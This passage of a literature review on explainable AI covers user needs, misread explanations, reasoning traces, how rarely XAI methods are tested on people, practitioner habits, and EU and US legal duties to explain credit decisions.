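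The researchers listed questions that users might ask, grouped into nine categories, to give the designers something to react to. The table applies the categories to the refused loan.

| Category | Question about the loan | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model judge applications in general? | Overall feature weights, or rules that approximate the model |
| Why | Why did it refuse this one? | An attribution list |
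| Why not | Why didn't it approve this one? | A counterfactual |
| What if | What would it do if her income were $60,000? | A chart of its output at different incomes |
| How to be that | What would have to change for an approval? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the refusal? | A rule that guarantees the refusal |
| Input | What data did the bank train it on? | A description of the data |
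| Output | What does its score mean? | A description of the score |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Test results |

The bank could answer the last three questions without an explainer. For the others, even a method that suits the question may give an incomplete answer. A decision tree that approximates the whole model, for example, may not accurately explain this applicant's refusal.

Liao, Gruen and Miller built the list by working out which questions each existing method could answer. That made it easy to connect questions to technology, but this approach leaves out any need that no current method serves. They added questions from the interviews to a later version.

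### Ten goals

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, went to users directly. They asked 32 people without technical training to consider four uses of AI: buying a house, using a self-driving car, checking their risk of diabetes and preparing for an exam. Participants chose, ranked and commented on different kinds of explanation for ten goals:

- trusting the AI to the right degree
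- ensuring safety
- detecting bias
- resolving a disagreement with the AI
- telling similar cases apart
- learning from the AI
- improving the predicted outcome
- communicating with other people
- writing reports
- balancing competing objectives

The researchers took the ten goals from earlier literature, so the study shows what people wanted for each goal but not whether they would have named the same goals themselves.

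For several goals, people wanted evidence that the system worked. To judge how far to trust it, they asked about its performance as well as its important features. For safety, they wanted test results from varied conditions, and for bias, they wanted the AI to perform well for minority groups. An explanation of one refusal can't provide any of this evidence. People who wanted to improve their own outcome asked for features they could control, but many of the lists that Cheon and colleagues tested didn't include them.

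Some medical staff have similar priorities. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes a 2019 study in which Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists about an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Besides its accuracy, the pathologists wanted to know what data it had been trained on and whether its judgments tended to be conservative or liberal. A pathologist who knows that a tool often calls borderline samples cancerous can allow for this in every case. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, yet the professionals consistently asked for explanations, apparently for some purpose other than deciding whether to trust the system.

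### Lenders and fraud investigators

*Identifying XAI User Needs* (Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, 2024) compared what researchers measure with what people working in finance ask for. It reviewed 73 papers that had tested explanations on users and listed the 30 qualities they measured. Eleven concerned the explanation itself, such as whether it was compact or satisfying. Another 17 concerned how it affected people's dealings with the AI, such as whether they found the system honest or engaging. Only two concerned results, namely whether people did the task better and whether they discovered anything new.

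The researchers then interviewed five people at each of two companies. One company lends to businesses. Its model gives underwriters, who assess loan risk, an approval score and the three factors that contributed most to it. The other company's model scores insurance claims for fraud and lists the top five factors. The interviewees repeatedly raised three needs that the papers had largely neglected.

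The most prominent need was actionability, or whether an explanation points to a next step. An engineer at the fraud company said investigators could see why the model had flagged a claim but responded, "okay, but what do you want me to do with this?" Only one of the 73 papers had measured actionability.

Interviewees at the fraud company also said they needed a coherent narrative. A claim handler can't tell from five separate warning signs what the fraud might have been or how the signs fit together. Nobody at the lender raised this, probably because assessing a loan is more like going through a checklist.

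The third need was context. At both companies, people treated the model's output as a starting point and combined it with their own information. An explanation that ignores this may answer a question the underwriter has already settled with a phone call.

The evidence about narratives is weaker than the rest because the fraud company's interviewees were developers and consultants, not claim handlers. Meeting the request could also be risky. The model may have given a claim a high score because five warning signs were present, without representing any story connecting them. Software that wrote such a story would have to invent the connections, and the handler might then investigate a fraud without any evidence of it.

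### Clinicians and the people who build their tools

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyzed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the AI's output and act on it in their existing work, and they valued new insights that suited the situation. The AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and judged the systems by performance metrics.

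This need and the pathologists' interest in a tool's overall behavior may arise at different times, which would explain the apparent conflict. Someone learning to use a tool has reason to ask what it tends to get wrong. Once she has a patient in front of her, she needs to know what a particular result means for the treatment. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help much with either question.

The clinicians also learned about the systems by experimenting with them, and largely relied on their institutions to establish whether a system could be trusted. They reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with uncertain or wrong outputs. A better explanation wouldn't fix that, because a doctor who can see that the AI is probably wrong still needs a hospital policy on whether she is allowed to overrule it.

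### Users who want different things

Users are harder to satisfy because they want different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of diagnosis with physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patients' stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were, possibly because a counterfactual suggests what a patient might change, while a physician first has to establish what is wrong.

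Needs vary within a profession too. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* draws on interviews with clinicians in Australian critical care. Some thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Others said the need depended on the decision, because choosing a bed for a patient calls for less explanation than distinguishing pneumonia from another lung disease.

The same person may want a different explanation when the outcome changes. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) gave each of 698 people in the US one of six written scenarios and asked them to rank six explanations of the AI's decision. Overall, participants preferred the complete explanation, which listed all the causes, although theories based on how people explain things to one another suggest that the best explanations are short and contrast the outcome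 with an alternative.

The refused loan was an exception, where the most popular explanations were a counterfactual and a comparison with someone the bank had approved. In a scenario about arriving 20 minutes late, people rated a comparison with their usual journey about as highly as the complete list. These scenarios were imaginary, and people who had just been refused a real loan might rank the explanations differently.

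Researchers and users also differ in what they consider important. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowdworkers with investment experience to rate 12 qualities of explanations from 1 to 5. The experts rated them for several AI applications, and the crowdworkers only for an investment adviser.

| Quality | Experts | Users |
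|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the AI's reasoning | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Open about its own limitations | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.15 | 4.26 |
| Answers follow-up questions | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Compact | 3.45 | 2.98 |
| Consistent with what the user knows | 3.23 | 3.71 |
| Tailored to the user | 3.14 | 3.88 |

Users and experts agreed on the most important qualities. In these rows, they differed most on tailoring, which experts rated second to last of the 12. Users put compactness last, which fits the popularity of complete explanations in the other survey. That ranking is a problem for researchers who use the number of features as a proxy for usefulness, although people who ask for a long explanation might still decide better with a short one.

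The ratings also depended on the purpose. Users rated faithfulness 4.78 for auditing a model, but when they had to find out what an AI could do, they rated ease of understanding and tailoring above faithfulness. One expert thought leaving out some details might help newcomers.

A bank can deal with many of these differences by giving officers one display and applicants another. This is harder when the desired qualities of an explanation conflict with each other. Liao, Zhang and colleagues point out that a complete explanation is seldom compact, and one that agrees with what the user already believes may not be faithful.

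An explanation can also satisfy one person while making another's job harder. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who arrive at an appointment convinced by an AI's fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to find out what is wrong and persuade the patient to give up the AI's answer.

### Users who misread what they see

People may not understand an explanation even when it is the kind they asked for. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed another 197. Data scientists should find explanations easier to read than most people do. The two tools were SHAP and a display of a generalized additive model, a type of model simple enough that a separate curve can show each feature's effect.

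The data came from a census, and the model predicted whether people had high incomes. Kaur and colleagues had introduced faults for the 11 participants to find. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the chart at 38. At least one data scientist accepted from the chart that being 38 raised people's incomes, instead of suspecting that something was wrong with the data.

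Few of the data scientists could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much or used them for the wrong purposes. The tools were public and widely used, which may have made them seem more reliable. These mistakes weaken the common argument that a bank can leave difficult explanations to its technical staff. If a developer misreads a chart and approves a faulty model, the fault affects every applicant.

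Laypeople misread explanations in other ways. Participants in *Invisible Users* who were shown a typical example, a standard case of the outcome the AI had predicted, could mistake it for a case similar to their own. An applicant who saw a typical refusal might conclude that the bank had compared her with the person refused. People also had trouble interpreting decision trees and charts of how two features interact. These comments are useful to a designer, but people can only report the misunderstandings they notice.

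### Users who prefer what doesn't help them

Asking people which explanations they prefer is not enough, because they don't always prefer the ones that help them most. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people making decisions about meals preferred explanations that listed ingredients, which left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Surveys of professionals suggest a similar gap between what people ask for and what protects them.

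In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Of the explanations they saw, a written report combined with a box drawn around the relevant part of the image got the highest ratings for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across all the explanation methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Physicians can therefore want explanations, like them and still be misled, although the survey doesn't show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust.

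Counterfactual explanations, which were popular with people imagining a refused loan, are another example. People said these explanations gave them something to apply to their own lives, but Buchholz considers them unsuitable for that use.

People may not know what influences their preferences. The crowdworkers in the table gave only moderate importance to consistency with what they already knew. But when Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues asked people to comment on their rankings of actual explanations, 135 of the 698 referred to features that they thought should or shouldn't matter. In the loan scenario, 17 mentioned employment and 17 mentioned income. One wrote that "income matters". These participants may have been partly rating the bank's reasons rather than the explanation. If the model had relied on something else, they might have preferred a false explanation that mentioned income.

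### When an explanation fits too well

Some users ask for explanations that match their expectations. Seven of the Australian clinicians wanted explanations to fit their mental model, and a senior doctor preferred one of two explanation methods because it agreed with what the doctor already believed.

Developers often test how plausible an explanation is by measuring how closely its heatmap matches an expert's outline of the important part of an image. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *The XAI alignment problem* that developers shouldn't use plausibility as a goal at all.

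The argument starts with two assumptions that people bring from ordinary conversation: that an explanation gives the speaker's real reasons, and that good reasons usually accompany a good conclusion. Both hold often enough among people to be useful, but neither is automatically true of an AI explanation.

Suppose a developer adjusts an explainer for brain scans until its heatmaps match doctors' outlines. If nothing requires the heatmaps to be faithful to the model, the explainer can learn to highlight the tumor on every scan, regardless of which part of the scan the model used, which breaks the first assumption. A model that relied on the hospital's name would then appear to rely on the tumor, and the developer could miss the fault they most need to find.

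The developer could require faithfulness as well. The heatmaps would then match better only if the model itself relied on the features that doctors use. This may reduce its accuracy, since other features might work better for a machine. The second assumption would also still fail, because a model can base its answer on the tumor and still get its severity wrong. Doctors who don't notice this will accept wrong answers because the reasons look sensible, while those who do may stop trusting the right answers too.

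Jin, Li and Hamarneh propose that explanations should look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong, a property they call verifiability. A developer can measure it as the correlation between the plausibility of the explanations and the quality of the model's decisions.

A made-up example shows why this could matter more than average plausibility. An AI classifies 100 scans and gets 80 right. A doctor accepts its answer whenever the explanation looks plausible. Otherwise she decides for herself, and she is right 80 percent of the time when she does.

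| Explainer | Plausible when AI is right | Plausible when AI is wrong | Plausible overall | Doctor's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plausible | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Plausible regardless of correctness | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 80% |
| Plausibility tracks correctness | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 75% | 90% |

With the first explainer, the doctor accepts every answer, so she does exactly as well as the AI. With the second, she rejects 25 answers, but the AI got 20 of those right and so does she, so she again does only as well as the AI. With the third, she also rejects 25 answers, but the AI got only 10 of those right. She gets 20 of them right herself, which brings her total to 90 with the 70 correct answers she accepted. The second and third explainers give plausible explanations equally often, but the correlation between plausibility and correctness is zero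 for the second and 0.58 for the third.

The example assumes that the doctor does as well on the rejected scans as on any others, but the scans that confuse the AI may also be hard for her. If she got only half of the 25 right, her total would fall to between 82 and 83 percent, still slightly better than the AI. If she got fewer than 10 right, she would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers.

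A developer who optimized only for the correlation could end up with a heatmap that conveys nothing more than a confidence score, much like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. Jin, Li and Hamarneh avoid this by requiring explanations to be faithful first. But that limits how far a developer can raise the correlation, because a model will sometimes be wrong for reasons that look good.

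Their measure also penalizes discoveries. If a model graded tumors correctly by using tissue outside the tumor that no doctor has thought to examine, a faithful heatmap would look implausible and lower the score. Jin, Li and Hamarneh allow for a different measure for each purpose, and someone hoping to learn from the AI would need one that didn't penalize surprising explanations. Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that computed scores can't replace studies with people.

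Jin, Li and Hamarneh don't dismiss the clinicians' complaint either. In their earlier work with neurosurgeons who graded brain tumors, the doctors preferred heatmaps that missed important features to heatmaps that included irrelevant ones, which confused them. The researchers blame the heatmap's form. It highlights a region but leaves the doctor to infer that the region shows tumor enhancement, and that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumor. If the region is unexpected, she doesn't have the knowledge to make those inferences.

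As a remedy, they suggest describing the highlighted feature as well as its location, so that the doctor can follow reasoning that differs from her own. They compare this to teaching an alien to speak a human language without telling it what to say.

### Reasoning that language models write out

Many language models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. Two studies from 2025 suggest that people can't read a trace as they would read a person's reasoning, even though it seems to fill the gaps that a heatmap leaves by describing intermediate steps in ordinary language.

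In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues used four kinds of reasoning trace to train smaller language models to answer questions. One kind came directly from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Two others were summaries and explanations of R1's traces. An algorithm produced the fourth kind, whose steps were verifiably correct. The researchers also asked 100 people to rate how interpretable each kind was.

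The models performed best after training on R1's original traces, which people rated the least interpretable. A text can therefore help a model reach an answer without giving a person much help in understanding that answer. A company could show users a summary instead, which they would probably like better, but the summary could omit a step that mattered.

Mosh Levy and colleagues tested people's understanding of reasoning traces, rather than asking for ratings, in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They asked participants which earlier step in a trace had influenced a later one, and determined the correct answers by changing the text and measuring the effect on what the model wrote next. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 percent. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's answer was right only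 42 percent of the time.

More worryingly, readers often agreed on a wrong interpretation, presumably because they connected the steps as they would in a person's argument. If the text had only confused them, their answers would have been scattered. For the refused applicant, a trace might discuss her debts, then her income, and then conclude that she can't afford the loan. She would naturally think the discussion of debts led to the conclusion and contest that part, though removing it might not have changed the conclusion.

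Traces can still be useful despite these results. A student can check an argument about a logic question without knowing which sentences influenced the model, and the LSAT experiment with ChatGPT-5's explanations suggests that checking it can help. The risk is greater for someone who treats the text as a record of how the model decided.

### Interactive, tailored and question-driven explanations

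Several researchers hope to solve these problems by letting users' questions determine the explanation. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the earlier question bank into a procedure. A design team collects users' questions, uses them to choose explanation methods, then designs the explanations and evaluates how well they answer the questions. To follow this procedure, the bank would ask refused applicants what they want to know before installing SHAP.

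The procedure should prevent some obvious mismatches, such as giving a list of weights to someone who asked how to get approved. Liao, Pribić and colleagues demonstrated it with a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. One demonstration shows that a team can follow the procedure, but not that the system's users make better decisions than they would with an explanation chosen another way. People can also misread an explanation that answers their question.

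Interactive explanations let people ask for more as they go. For example, an applicant could restrict a counterfactual to changes she could make within a year. Participants in *Invisible Users* asked for something similar. They wanted to choose the outcome, the features and the range of values. They also wanted to compare similar cases side by side, and to see atypical examples to check for bias and unsafe behavior.

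Sovrano and Vitali's experiment, in which people could explore an explanation of a credit decision, gives modest support for this approach. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues cite another experiment in which people relied less on the AI's mistakes when they helped decide what the explanation contained. Contributing may make people think about the case before they see the AI's reasons, but asking them for their own decision first could do the same.

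The difficulty with offering explanations on request is that users have to decide when to ask. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, quotes a clinician who would open an explanation if the AI's estimate of a patient's risk differed from their own, but probably not if the two agreed. Checking only disagreements saves time and catches errors the clinician doesn't share, but when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, nobody looks at the explanation. A hospital could address this by showing explanations for a random sample of cases in which they agree.

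The case for tailoring explanations is strongest when they are tailored to a person's task, because a bank can test whether each explanation helps with that task. Tailoring them to a person's preferences is riskier, because software that learned which explanations each officer liked could learn to name the factors she already believed in. The explanations would then become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and officers would report that they had improved.

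Tailoring explanations also requires more testing. If a bank uses a single explanation, it only needs to compare officers who see it with officers who don't. If it uses four versions for each of three groups of staff, it has to test 12 combinations, with fewer people available for each. If a language model writes a new explanation for every officer and every case, each explanation is used only once, so the bank would have to test the system that writes them.

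## How explanations come to be adopted in research, practice and law

Few new explanation methods get even one such comparison. The exact share is uncertain, because researchers' estimates of the share of papers that test explanations on people range from under 1 percent to more than half.

### Counting the papers that test explanations on people

The lowest and highest figures for the share of explainable AI papers that test their methods on people come from the same count. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained a term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read the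 253, removed 16 that were off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested a method on people. Those 128 papers are 0.7 percent of the 18,254 and 54 percent of the 237.

The 0.7 percent figure is almost certainly too low, because it counts the 18,001 papers outside the 253 as untested although nobody read them. The search for human testing looked for "human" or "user" followed almost immediately by a word from a short list, which included "experiment", "trial", "evaluation" and "interview" but not "study". It could also have missed papers that clearly tested with people, since an abstract that described "a user study with 200 participants" would not have matched unless it contained another phrase that did.

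In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analyzed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would rise to 3.3 percent. Suh and colleagues anticipated a possible undercount and pointed out that even ten times as many tests would bring the share to only 7 percent.

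The large denominator also lowers the figure. A search for any mention of explainable or transparent AI is likely to return papers that had no new explanation to test, such as discussions of transparency policy. Suh and colleagues tried to correct for this by assuming that the whole collection had the same proportion of off-topic papers as the 253, which left the result at about 0.7 percent. But papers that mention user evaluation in their abstracts are probably more likely to be about an explanation method than papers that don't, so the correction may be too small.

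The 54 percent has the opposite problem, because it covers only papers that advertised some human involvement, so it is surprising that the figure isn't higher. Some of the other 109 papers described their models as explainable by design and so not needing testing. Others used data from people to train a model, or compared a model's explanations with labels that people had written, without showing the explanations to anyone.

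Counts limited to particular conferences or subjects fall between these extremes. Suh and colleagues cite the review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, and a survey by Wells and Bednarz of explanations for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR.

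| Papers counted | Number of papers | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| XAI papers in Scopus | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Those that mention human testing in the title or abstract | 237 | 54% |
| XAI papers at leading AI conferences | 300 | About 20% |
| XAI papers at three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2024 | 617 | 11% |
| Papers on explainable reinforcement learning | 25 | 32% |

The 11 percent figure comes from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them. If the model wrongly reported a user study 12 percent of the time, it could produce a figure this small even if no paper contained one. However, the 25 answers were spread over all the questions, and a user study is probably easier to recognize than, say, a formal definition, so the error rate for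 user studies may be lower. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so it describes the habits of machine-learning researchers rather than of everyone who works on explanations.

It would be more informative to count user studies only among papers that claim some practical benefit. In the same collection, 76 percent of papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete use for their explanations. Even if every user study was in one of those papers, only about one in seven of those papers would have included a user study. By comparison, 56 percent of all the papers claimed to have tested faithfulness.

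All of these counts include any test on people, regardless of its quality. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one had grammatical errors or faulty logic. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they reviewed did not compare explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations, did not discuss their limitations, and could not be reproduced. Most also used participants and settings very different from the intended ones.

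The missing baseline is the most damaging of these defects. Without a group that sees only the AI's answer, researchers can credit an explanation with a gain that came from the answer, as the experiment with visual puzzles showed. The share of papers that show whether an explanation helped anyone must therefore be smaller than the share with a user study.

### How practitioners choose a method

People who use explainers at work could in principle make up for this by running their own tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. When asked why they chose it, 52.9 percent mentioned that it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1 percent mentioned its popularity, and only 29.4 percent mentioned rigorous research behind it. Popularity and ease of use probably reinforce each other, because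 a popular method attracts better software and more tutorials, which make it easier for the next person to use.

Of the 34 people, four (11.8 percent) had run a user study, but 26 (76.5 percent) said the explanations had been moderately or significantly helpful. At least 22 therefore judged the explanations helpful without having run a user study.

They had other grounds for this belief. Fifteen had compared the explanations with what experts knew, 13 had made quick sanity checks, and 12 had computed scores. But comparing an explanation with expert knowledge mainly measures its plausibility. Eight people had either assumed faithfulness or not checked it, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

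The sample gives little reason to generalize from the 76.5 percent. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 88 percent. The respondents were not randomly selected, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. They also cite the experiment in which data scientists trusted charts that they misread. Someone who wrongly concluded from such a chart that being 38 raises people's incomes could sincerely have reported that the chart helped.

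The optimism is more credible for some purposes than others. Eighteen respondents had used explanations for debugging, where the work itself can provide a test. If an attribution list leads a developer to suspect that a model relies on message headers, she can remove the headers, retrain the model and see what happens. Twenty had wanted explanations to increase trust. A project can increase trust whether or not that trust is warranted, and nothing in the work would show whether it is.

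Moshkovitz and colleagues write that practitioners ignore computed scores because nobody has shown that the scores matter for their work. The survey found that only about a third used such scores, but this doesn't show why the rest didn't. They may not have known about the scores or had time to use them.

The survey also suggests that practitioners and researchers have different interests. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of method among the 34 respondents, 24 of whom used it, but only 18 percent of the conference papers were about it. The most common subject of the papers, at 31 percent, was concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders. The respondents who used attribution named 16 different techniques. Eight respondents had not known which method to choose, and nine had not known how to set its parameters.

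In 2020 Umang Bhatt and colleagues published interviews with about 50 people from roughly 30 organizations. Most of the explanations these organizations had deployed were for machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, not for the people the models affected. Chatbots have since shown written explanations to many more people, so the finding no longer describes well who sees explanations, but it may still describe how companies come to have particular tools. For example, a bank's engineer might install SHAP to find faults in a model, and the bank might later use it to produce reasons for refusal letters because it is already installed. SHAP's success in debugging would not be evidence that applicants can use its explanations.

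Fifteen of the 34 respondents to the 2026 survey reported difficulty explaining the results to end users, and 13 reported difficulty fitting explanations into existing work. A small trial could have revealed both problems before anyone built the explainer into a product.

### Interpretability tools inside AI laboratories

Developers of large AI models also use explanations, and they can often measure whether an explanation helps without recruiting study participants. In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published such a test of the features that sparse autoencoders find inside a model. The team wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests unlike those used to train the detector.

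One type of detector used the autoencoder's features. The other was a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted directly to the model's internal numbers with no attempt to make them readable. The probe did better, particularly on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it had earlier released a large public collection of them.

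Detecting harmful requests is a favorable task for a probe because the developer knows what to look for and can supply labeled examples, which is impossible when searching for a fault that nobody suspects. The DeepMind team found the autoencoders helpful for noticing problems in poor-quality data and kept them as one tool among several. The experiment measured how well the features worked as input to a detector, but not how much a person learns from reading the features' labels.

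In December 2025 the team described a broader change of policy, which it called pragmatic interpretability. It said researchers should start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a task with a measurable result as a proxy for it, and try the simplest methods first, turning to more elaborate ones only if those fall short. The team no longer treats reverse-engineering a whole model as the main goal.

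This makes usefulness a condition for continuing a line of research, which is stricter than asking for evidence before a product goes on sale. The condition also depends on how well the stand-in task represents the real one. A method that finds a fault researchers planted in a small model may not find one that arose by itself in a large model, just as a method that helps volunteers predict a model's output may not help a loan officer decide.

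The same comparison with simple alternatives recurs in the 2026 literature, including in Orgad and colleagues' checklist. Sparse autoencoders became popular before anyone had compared them with a simple alternative on a practical task. Once researchers made that comparison, at least one major laboratory acted on the result within months, though other researchers still use the tool, as Tripathy and Buckmann did in their 2026 study of mortgage applications. A developer who pays for a tool and suffers when it fails has good reason to act on such a result, whereas a bank that sends an unhelpful letter bears few of the consequences.

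### Explanation as a duty in European law

Law can create that incentive, or at least ensure that applicants receive some explanation. Only three of the 34 survey respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations, but legal duties determine what many refused applicants see.

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the leading European case. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing too low. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and another asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

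In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court required companies to tell a person which of her data they used and how they actually used it. The information must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over the algorithm or listing every computational step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

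According to the Court's press release, the explanation "must enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision". The Court thus defines a good explanation by what its recipient can do with it, much as advocates of usefulness do. But it did not require companies to find out whether recipients can understand and challenge the decision. A bank can have its lawyers approve a letter, send it to thousands of people, and learn that it was inadequate only if one of them complains.

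Legal experts' judgment of an explanation can't replace testing it on applicants, and their approval may be hard to get anyway. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP values and cases that had received a different outcome. They collected nine questionnaires and conducted six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights. The study is too small to show how common these opinions are, but it does show that an explanation method's popularity is a poor guide to its legal adequacy.

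In official guidance, regulators have at times asked for reassurance as well as information. State and colleagues quote an example from a group of European data protection authorities, in which a lender rejects an application because of a credit score. The lender explains the score and the reasons for the decision. It also tells the applicant that the process helps it lend fairly and responsibly, and that it regularly tests its scoring methods for fairness and effectiveness. The example mentions no test of the explanation itself.

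SmarterArticles also describes a paper by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot show a person whether the decision about her was wrong. They are right about what the methods compute, since a SHAP list describes the model's behavior but does not assess whether it is correct. An applicant may still find an error by combining the explanation with what she knows. For example, if the letter states the income the model used, she can see whether that figure is out of date. Whether many applicants would notice such errors is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the mathematics or the judgment.

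The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court has interpreted this to include a credit score that plays a determining role in a lender's decision. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of a consumer's ability to repay that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, have a person look at the case, and request a review.

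Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a company or public body bases on the output of a high-risk AI system and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, points out that Article 86 matters only where the person has no such right under the GDPR. One example might be a loan refusal by an officer who considered a model's recommendation but really did make up her own mind.

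The start date of this right is confusing. Article 86 falls under the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, but it did not change that date or Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for applying those rules to the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness.

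The postponed rules include Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. According to a 2025 working paper from the Council of the EU, written while the delay was still a proposal, no system is high-risk until Article 6 applies. On this reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026 but entitles nobody to an explanation before December 2027. A claimant could object that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and a court might agree. For now, a refused borrower has a firmer basis for requesting an explanation under the GDPR or the rules on consumer credit.

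Article 86 is no more specific than the GDPR about what makes an explanation good. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) warns companies that Article 86 gives them no detailed instructions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer organizations, asks the EU for guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful, actionable and linked to redress. These guidelines could specify a result to measure, such as the proportion of applicants who can identify a mistake in their own file after reading the explanation.

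### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law sets more concrete requirements for the letter. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's principal reasons for refusing credit to be specific. A lender can't merely report that the applicant's score was too low. The rule's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, which amounts to requiring faithfulness.

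The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For instance, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. A notice could therefore apparently list "monthly income" for the person in Cheon and colleagues' data whom the model would have approved only with a lower income. That reason would be specific and accurate, but it would mislead the applicant.

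The commentary also states that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender could test this by randomly assigning applicants to receive two, four or six reasons and then asking them what they would change. The commentary offers no such evidence. Four may be a sensible limit, but that isn't obvious, given the surveys in which people preferred complete explanations to short ones.

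Adverse-action notices, as these letters are called, can do some good even if applicants don't understand them. A lender that has to record its reasons will find it harder to hide discrimination, and an examiner can compare the stated reasons with the lender's files. For that purpose, the accuracy of the reasons matters more than their clarity to applicants.

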